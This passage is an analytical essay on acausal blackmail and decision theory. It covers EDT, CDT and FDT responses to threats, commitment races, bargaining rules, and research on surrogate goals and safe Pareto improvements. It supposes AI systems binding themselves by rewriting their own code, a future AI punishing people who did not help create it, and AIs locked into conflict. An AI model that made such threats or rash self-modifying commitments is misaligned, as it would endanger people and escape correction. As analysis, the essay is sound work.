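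Another reply is that the agent may be a simulation the predictor is using to make its prediction. The simulation reads the letter whether or not the house has termites, so reading it is weaker evidence about termites. Suppose the prior chance of termites is 50%. If the agent uses the self-sampling assumption and her reference class includes only observers in her own state, the chance stays at 50% whether she pays or refuses, so she has no reason to pay. Under the self-indication assumption, the chance is 1/3 if she pays and 2/3 if she refuses, so she still pays. The reply works only under some theories of self-locating belief.

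Isaacs and Levinstein think XOR blackmail supports the charge that EDT tells agents to manage the news instead of the world, but *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (2024) offers a case without a predictor. John's captors have tossed a coin and will torture him if it landed tails. In each of two rounds, a light flashes red or green. The probability of red is 90% if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to make sure any later light is also red. His captors then erase his memory of the round. He is certain that he will make the same choice every time he sees red.

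If John doesn't pay, a red light makes him 90% confident that he will be tortured. If he pays, he might be in the second round after a green light in the first, where the chance of torture is only 50%, so his overall credence in torture is between 50% and 90%. Under EDT, he should pay the dollar to have this lower credence, even though the coin has already landed. Under CDT and FDT, he should keep the dollar.

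Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that some theories of self-locating belief would invalidate this reasoning, and that a ratification rule would plausibly change EDT's advice. But if they are right about standard EDT, an agent that follows it can spend money to get better news about its fate even when nobody is predicting its actions.

### Understanding a theory and acting on it

*Slate*'s warning also confuses understanding a decision theory with acting on it. A CDT agent may understand FDT well, and may have to if it wants to predict what an FDT threatener will do. Understanding FDT could even lead the CDT agent to comply with a later agent that it would otherwise have expected to leave it alone. Someone else might take one box in Newcomb's problem on instinct, without having heard of any decision theory, and a predictor would only need to know that they will take one box.

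Casper sees no inherent reason to expect advanced AI systems to use one coherent decision theory for everything. He also suggests that a very capable system could have a stable weakness that seldom or never shows in ordinary use but leads to bad choices in unusual situations. If so, an AI's answers to questions about decision theory might be poor evidence of what it would do if it believed in a threat.

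Being undecided between theories can also leave an agent exposed. Suppose an agent is fairly confident in CDT but gives EDT a credence of *c*, and weighs each theory's advice by how much is at stake according to that theory. It is certain that a distant predictor with 99% accuracy will punish predicted refusal. According to CDT, complying loses it 1 for nothing. According to EDT, complying improves its prospects by 8.8 (from a loss of 9.9 to a loss of 1.1). The agent should comply when

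8.8*c* > 1 − *c*,

which means *c* is above about 10%. If the punishment is a loss of 1,000 instead of 10, a credence in EDT of just over 0.1% is enough. An agent doesn't have to hedge like this. It could simply act on the theory it finds most plausible, and then a confident believer in CDT would refuse however severe the punishment was.

### Unmoved and still harmed

Disbelief can stop a threat from influencing an agent, but the threatener may still harm the agent. If Dr. Evil and Dup both dismiss the PDF's message, for example, Dr. Evil is safe on the moon but the PDF tortures Dup.

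If a later AI punishes every refuser, it will also punish people who were sure it would never exist. As with unaware agents, it can exempt them only if it can tell them apart from people who only pretend to disbelieve. A published refutation is some evidence of sincerity, but a frightened person might also write one in the hope of being spared.

A person also can't become sincerely sceptical just because it would be safer. If someone finds the premises convincing, the advantages of disbelief aren't evidence that the premises are false. They might look for counterarguments and find good ones, but then the counterarguments would have changed their mind.

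Rejecting the idea that choices can matter without causing anything is a different kind of scepticism, because it isn't a prediction about what will happen. A CDT agent may agree that the distant predictor exists, that it is 99% accurate, and that CDT agents do much worse than EDT agents if it punishes every predicted refuser. The agent can still say refusing was right, because by the time it chose, complying would only have made things worse.

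## Does a policy of refusing take an agent out of the class?

An agent may accept every premise of a threat and still have a policy of refusing to comply. A threatener that foresees the refusal has nothing to gain by threatening, so it might leave the agent alone, though this depends mostly on the threatener.

### Mechanical blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares work through the most favourable case in Mechanical Blackmail, a variant of Soares and Fallenstein's Counterfactual Blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her target. She has written a program that will publish it unless the target wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, she can't stop it. She doesn't want to incriminate herself, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the target will pay, and she is a perfect predictor. The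 program sends the target a letter when it starts.

If the letter arrives, a CDT agent reasons that paying $1,000 will stop the program and prevent a $1,000,000 loss, so it pays. An EDT agent also pays, because once the program is running, paying is much better news than refusing. The blackmailer foresees both responses, so she threatens both agents. Either agent would have been willing to spend money beforehand to bind itself to refuse.

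An FDT agent refuses to pay because it considers what would follow from each possible output of its decision procedure. If the procedure outputs "pay" on receiving the letter, the blackmailer predicts this and runs the program, and the agent loses $1,000. If it outputs "refuse", she predicts that and never runs the program or sends the letter, so the agent loses nothing.

The policy works only if the agent would really refuse with the letter in its hand. Suppose the blackmailer is slightly fallible, and 0.09% of the time she wrongly predicts that a refuser will pay. A policy of paying loses $1,000 every time, while a policy of refusing loses $900 on average (0.0009 × $1,000,000). An FDT agent refuses even when it is holding the letter and knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake. The two policies break even at an error rate of 0.1%, and above that rate an FDT agent pays. (Yudkowsky and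 Soares write that it pays at 0.011%, but refusing would then lose only $110 on average, so they presumably meant 0.11%.)

Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that this kind of refusal can be irrational even when it was rational to become someone who refuses. He imagined two people on a desert island, one of whom has a bomb and enslaves the other by threatening to blow them both up. The bomber always carries out his threats, and each can see what the other is disposed to do. The slave frees himself by becoming someone who ignores threats, since the bomber then has no reason to make any. One day the bomber forgets about the change and demands a coconut, the slave refuses, and both die.

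Yudkowsky and Soares reject that split between the best disposition and the best act. But a threatener only needs to know what its target will do, so Parfit's slave and an FDT agent deter it equally well. Unlike an FDT agent, Parfit's slave has to change himself to become someone who refuses, and he has to do so before the threatener makes its prediction.

### When the threatener predicts badly

Refusing works in Mechanical Blackmail because the blackmailer predicts well, loses a lot if the program runs to completion, and can tell refusers from payers before she threatens anyone. Few real threateners would meet all these conditions.

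With the illustrative payoffs, if a threatener mistakes a refuser for a complier with probability *e*, a policy of refusing loses 10*e* on average. This is better than always complying when *e* is below 10%. If the punishment is a loss of 1,000, *e* has to be below 0.1%, and if it is a loss of a million, below one in a million. So the harsher the threat, the more accurate the threatener has to be for refusing to be the better policy.

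A threatener also has less reason to be careful when it loses little by making a mistake. The blackmailer needed to be almost certain of payment, but a threatener with the illustrative payoffs would go ahead even if it were 80% sure the target would refuse.

Some threateners don't predict how their targets will respond. In an online discussion of whether rational agents can be blackmailed, one participant imagined being mugged in an alley and lecturing the muggers about counterfactual reasoning. He thought they might well stab him. Even if his policy of refusing were firm, the muggers would not have considered it before choosing him.

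### When punishing is no loss

A policy of refusing works by making threats unprofitable, so it doesn't deter someone who would gain by carrying out the harm anyway. A bank that says "Pay your mortgage or we'll repossess your house" would repossess to recover its money, so a borrower who refuses on principle loses the house. By the baseline used in this discussion, the bank is making an offer, even though it sounds like a threat, and an agent that refuses threats needs to be able to tell the two apart.

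Reputation can also make punishing worthwhile. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that carrying out a threat can signal ruthlessness and make later threats more credible, and that members of the mafia may gain respect by it. The article says the effects on reputation are probably bad for the threatener in most cases, but that this is very uncertain. If the reputation were worth 2, a threatener with the illustrative payoffs would gain from punishing a target even if it had always known the target would refuse.

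A distant threatener can't earn a reputation in the usual way, because agents it can't reach can't watch it punish anyone. They might still predict its policy, though. If it spares every refuser it recognises, its targets have a reason to refuse, so it may prefer to spare no refusers.

### Threateners that don't respond

If a threatener will harm its target whether or not the target complies, complying only adds to the loss. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar case, Death in Damascus. Death tells a woman in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. He has already predicted where she will be, and she can flee to Aleppo for $1,000. An FDT agent accepts that Death will be wherever she goes, so she stays and saves the money. A CDT agent treats Death's location as fixed, so she always prefers the city where she doesn't expect to be.

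Other threateners punish every refusal but spare anyone who complies, and nothing they could learn about the target would change this. People who discuss the subject compare them to stones or boulders. A boulder rolls down a hill whatever anyone's policy is, so the sensible response is to get out of its way. Samin, in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, thinks FDT and UDT agents give in to such threateners by default, as long as doing so doesn't attract more of them.

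However, a threatener could build a machine that punishes refusal automatically, and do so only because it foresaw that targets would give in. A policy of refusing would then have prevented the machine from being built. Suppose a target that gives in would face both accidental punishers and machines built for the purpose, while a target that refuses would face only the accidental ones. If a target loses 1 each time it gives in and 10 each time it refuses, refusing is the better policy when there would be more than nine purpose-built machines for every accidental punisher. Nobody can estimate that ratio for distant agents.

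### When the threatener can't tell who would refuse

When a threatener knows only a general description of its targets, one agent's refusal hardly changes whether the threat is worth making. For example, a government threatens to jail people who don't pay taxes. A participant in an online discussion doubted that a citizen would gain by sometimes refusing to pay, since nearly everyone else pays and the government would punish the one who refused.

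Refusers who share a decision procedure can do better. In the earlier class of 100 agents with 30 compliers, suppose that 15 of the 30 run the same procedure. If that procedure switches to refusing, only 15 compliers are left. The threatener would now gain 75 and lose 85, so it makes no threat. The 15 who switched each lose nothing instead of 1, and the 70 who were already refusing are no longer punished.

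If only 10 of the compliers shared the procedure, their switching to refusal would leave 20 compliers. The threat would still be profitable, and each of the 10 would lose 10 instead of 1. So an FDT agent in this position has to estimate how many others are deciding as it does.

### Committing first

So far the threatener has looked at the target's policy before deciding whether to make a threat, but it could instead commit to a threat first and consider the target later. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes how agents can end up racing to do this. He considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences, even when someone has bullied them into their present options. Such agents will threaten anyone likely to give in, and will give in to anyone who has already made a credible threat, so each wants to commit first.

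| Who commits before learning about the other | What happens | Target | Threatener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the threatener | The target complies | −1 | +5 |
| Only the target | There is no threat | 0 | 0 |
| Both | The target refuses and the threatener punishes | −10 | −1 |

An agent moves second if it works out what the other has committed to before it settles its own policy, even if it was born a thousand years earlier. Because the order of moves doesn't depend on clock time, distant agents could have such a race.

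A threatener and a target can both have good reasons to commit and still end up in conflict. With the illustrative payoffs, a threatener should commit if it thinks more than 1/6 of its targets would give in to an existing commitment, and a target should commit to refusing if it thinks fewer than 10% of threateners have committed regardless. The threatener can accept a higher risk of conflict because it has less to lose. If a threatener estimates that 20% of targets would give in, and a target estimates that 5% of threateners have committed regardless, both will commit, and the target will lose 10 if they meet.

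Kokotajlo worries that artificial agents could make rash commitments more easily than people do. An AI may be able to bind itself by altering its own code, and the pressure to commit early would lead it to do so before it had thought things through. He recalls resolving to be updateless from then on when he first learned about updatelessness. He is now glad that he couldn't actually commit to anything then.

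One obvious defence is for a target not to model any threatener until it has settled its own policy. In the game of Chicken, a driver can throw her steering wheel out of the window to show that she won't swerve, but this won't influence the other driver if he is wearing a blindfold. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally relied on this idea, arguing that a superintelligence could resist acausal influence by not simulating the other side until it had committed. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and claimed only that the proposed solution might keep slightly incompatible commitments from escalating into disaster. A threatener can also decline to model its target, which makes the last row of the table possible.

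### Giving in five times out of six

Yudkowsky thinks commitment races happen only between agents that respond foolishly to an opponent who seems committed. He illustrates the response he prefers with the Ultimatum game, in which two players divide $10 and get nothing if they fail to agree. Suppose he thinks $5 each is fair, but the other player insists on $6 and threatens to leave them both with nothing. Yudkowsky would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player would then get slightly less than $5 on average (5/6 × $6), which is no better than asking for a fair split. Committing earlier doesn't help the other player, because the probability depends only on what they demand.

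The same rule applies to other demands. The responder agrees to a demand of *x* dollars with probability just below 5/*x*, so that the demander gains slightly less than $5 on average.

| Demand | Chance of agreeing (just below) | Demander's average | Responder's average | Average lost by both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | agrees | $5 | $5 | $0 |
| $6 | 83% | $5 | $3.33 | $1.67 |
| $7.50 | 67% | $5 | $1.67 | $3.33 |
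| $9 | 56% | $5 | $0.56 | $4.44 |

The responder loses something under this policy whenever somebody makes an unfair demand anyway, but less than it would if it refused outright and got nothing.

A target can treat an acausal threat in the same way. The fair outcome for a threatener that is owed nothing is 0, so with the illustrative payoffs the target can comply almost one time in six without making the threat profitable. Against a threatener that has committed regardless, this reduces the target's average loss only slightly, from 10 to about 8.5. The improvement is even smaller if the threatener loses less by punishing. If it loses 0.01 instead of 1, the target can comply only about once in 500 times.

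### Disagreeing about what is fair

Yudkowsky's rule needs a fair division to start from, and intelligent agents may not agree on one. Kokotajlo mentions two standard definitions of fairness. The Nash bargaining solution picks the division that maximises the product of the two players' gains. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each player the same fraction of its maximum possible gain.

Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing $10, and Ben has no use for more than $5. The Nash solution gives them $5 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution divides the money in proportion to the most each could have hoped for, which is $10 for Ann and $5 for Ben, so she gets $6.67 and he gets $3.33. If Ann sincerely thinks the second solution is fair and Ben thinks the first is, her demand looks to him like extortion. If he follows Yudkowsky's rule, he accepts it 75% of the time, and otherwise both get nothing. In Kokotajlo's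 version, two AIs have each committed to punish bullying heavily, and such a disagreement locks them into all-out war. Randomising is much less destructive, but it doesn't remove the conflict.

A threat to torture someone who has never heard of the threatener leaves less room for honest disagreement about what is fair, because under most definitions of fairness the fair outcome is for no threat to be made. The disagreement matters more when the threatener thinks the target owes it something, as Roko's AI might think of people who could have helped create it.

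Another objection comes from the comments on *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which studies conflict between AIs. Its author grants that threatening someone known to follow Yudkowsky's rule would be irrational, but points out that the threatener may have expected the target to follow some other policy when it committed to the threat. Nothing the target does now can change that expectation. The author also thinks it debatable whether FDT, as usually defined, never gives in, and the error rates in Mechanical Blackmail support that doubt.

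A related objection is that an opponent could make commitments about the rule itself. It could, for example, commit to punishing anyone whose idea of a fair share differs from its own, hoping that others will adopt its idea to avoid punishment. Yudkowsky replies that he would still refuse, so the opponent would gain nothing. His critic answers that Yudkowsky would lose money too, and asks why most superintelligences should share his stubbornness rather than the opponent's. I think that is the right question, but reasoning about the game can't settle it because the answer depends on what other agents are like.

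Wei Dai, who devised UDT, wrote in the same discussion that he had thought about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer in one game into a decision theory. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a basic problem he couldn't resolve, and said he was describing properties that a solution would need.

### What has anyone proved?

According to LessWrong's account of the basilisk, the best general policy is probably to commit credibly to never giving in to blackmail, but nobody has formally defined a "blackmail-free equilibrium" in which such threats don't occur. As of 2026, there still appears to be no formal definition, although there are several partial results.

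Ordinary game theory doesn't rule out blackmail. With the illustrative payoffs, if the target always refuses and the threatener never threatens, neither can gain by changing its policy alone. But the same is true if the threatener punishes every refusal and the target always complies. The target would lose 10 instead of 1 by refusing, and the threatener already has the most it can get.

Letting the players read each other's source code makes good agreements possible, but it doesn't remove the bad equilibrium. In a program equilibrium, each player submits a program that can inspect the other's, and neither could do better by submitting a different one. Two programs can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma if each cooperates only when the other is committed to the same strategy. But a program that punishes refusal whatever it reads and a program that complies also form an equilibrium.

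Yudkowsky and Soares say they know of no fair problem in which FDT does systematically worse than a rival theory, where a fair problem is roughly one in which the outcome depends only on what the agent does. They haven't defined fairness formally, and they use an example to show why it is difficult. If somebody punishes anyone who acts the same way as a copy of a particular FDT agent, the outcome depends only on behaviour, yet that agent always loses. Their claim therefore covers only the problems tried so far, and it might not apply to a threatener that punishes agents for being refusers.

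Work on bargaining has produced more formal results. The CoCo value is an established way to divide gains when players can pay each other, but it rewards threats by giving a larger share to a player who invents a better way to hurt the others. A contributor to the Alignment Forum proposed the "ROSE value" as an alternative. For a simple case, where one player acts and the other can only pay, the contributor gives a proof that only one solution satisfies a short list of requirements, including immunity to threats. In the more general two-player version, giving each player a button that destroys some of the other's payoff doesn't change what anyone receives.

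But the contributor found thought experiments in which conditional threats still seemed to work, and had no argument that agents would arrive at this solution from more basic principles. In a later comment, the contributor reported a different candidate that provably avoids the problem with conditional threats but still needed a lot of work. These results show what threat-resistant bargaining could look like if everyone adopted it, but not that a threatener would adopt it.

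Research on safe Pareto improvements has the more modest aim of finding changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. The best-known example is a surrogate goal, which Caspar Oesterheld proposed in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Suppose a target comes to dislike the printing of a meaningless number as much as being tortured. A threatener can then threaten to print the number instead, and if the target refuses, nobody suffers.

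For this to work, the target must be just as likely to give in to the new threat as to the old one, and the threatener must lose slightly less by carrying out the new one. The agent therefore remains a target, and a slightly better one. If the threatener loses 0.5 instead of 1 by printing, the compliance rate it needs falls from 1/6 to 1/11. The outcome improves only when the threat fails.

The CLR agenda summarises a 2024 paper by DiGiovanni and colleagues, which gives conditions under which each agent would prefer to use the same safe Pareto improvement. The agents keep their original demands but agree that if these lead to conflict, each will propose an outcome that is better for both, and they will accept it if the proposals match. No agent then ends up worse off than if it had fully conceded. The results depend on assumptions about what the agents believe and what they can verify, which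 the agenda lists as open problems.

*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies commitments that the parties can check afterwards. It gives efficient methods for deciding whether a safe Pareto improvement exists in some settings, and shows that the problem is NP-hard in others, meaning no known method solves every case quickly. Two agents that never meet can't check anything afterwards, so they would have to rely on prediction. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* reports further progress on the agenda since April, after a workshop at which outside researchers stressed the need for more conceptual work.

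### Agents that can't show their policy

In ordinary bargaining, a policy deters others only if they can see it. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky, 2022) models a player who claims resources and another who sees the claim imperfectly before accepting or contesting it. Conflict occurs with positive probability even though both players know each other's preferences, and the risk rises as the observation gets noisier. When both players make claims, each is better off if the other can see its claims more precisely. Similarly, an agent that refuses threats wants others to see its refusal clearly.

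Center on Long-Term Risk's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* considers an agent, Alice, who pretends to have a surrogate goal instead of adopting one. If Bob, the threatener, realizes she is pretending, he threatens what she really cares about. He may do the same if she has adopted the goal but he thinks she is pretending, although she is then no worse off than if she had never adopted it.

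A commenter on Kokotajlo's post argued that any commitment is useless unless the other side learns of it. Kokotajlo replied that this problem largely disappears in the acausal case, and he seems to be right when the threatener is a good predictor. Such a threatener can predict the target's policy without being shown it, just as the target can predict the threat without receiving a message. The target therefore doesn't have to show that it would refuse, as long as it actually would.

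This is a demanding condition for a human, because a good predictor would go by what the person would do when frightened, not by what they had resolved to do when calm. Most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they loved, whatever they had said beforehand. (Kidnapping is rare anyway, largely because governments suppress it, and no government polices acausal threats.)

An unreliable refuser can do worse than someone who always gives in. Suppose a person would give in 20% of the time. That is above 1/6, so the threat is worth making. The person loses 1 when they give in and 10 when they refuse, for an average loss of 8.2. Someone who always gave in would lose 1, and someone who always refused would lose nothing if the threatener knew that they would refuse.

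A threatener on Earth that had to rely on evidence could also fail to recognise a firm refuser. If it misses more than 10% of firm refusers and punishes all those it misses, complying is the better policy. Few people could be confident that it would recognise them as firm refusers at least 90% of the time, since anyone can write that they never give in to threats.

All of this assumes that the threatener would really punish somebody. If it would only bluff, because humans can't tell a bluff from a real threat, then there is no real threat to deter. In that case a human does better by refusing, even if nobody ever finds out about the refusal.
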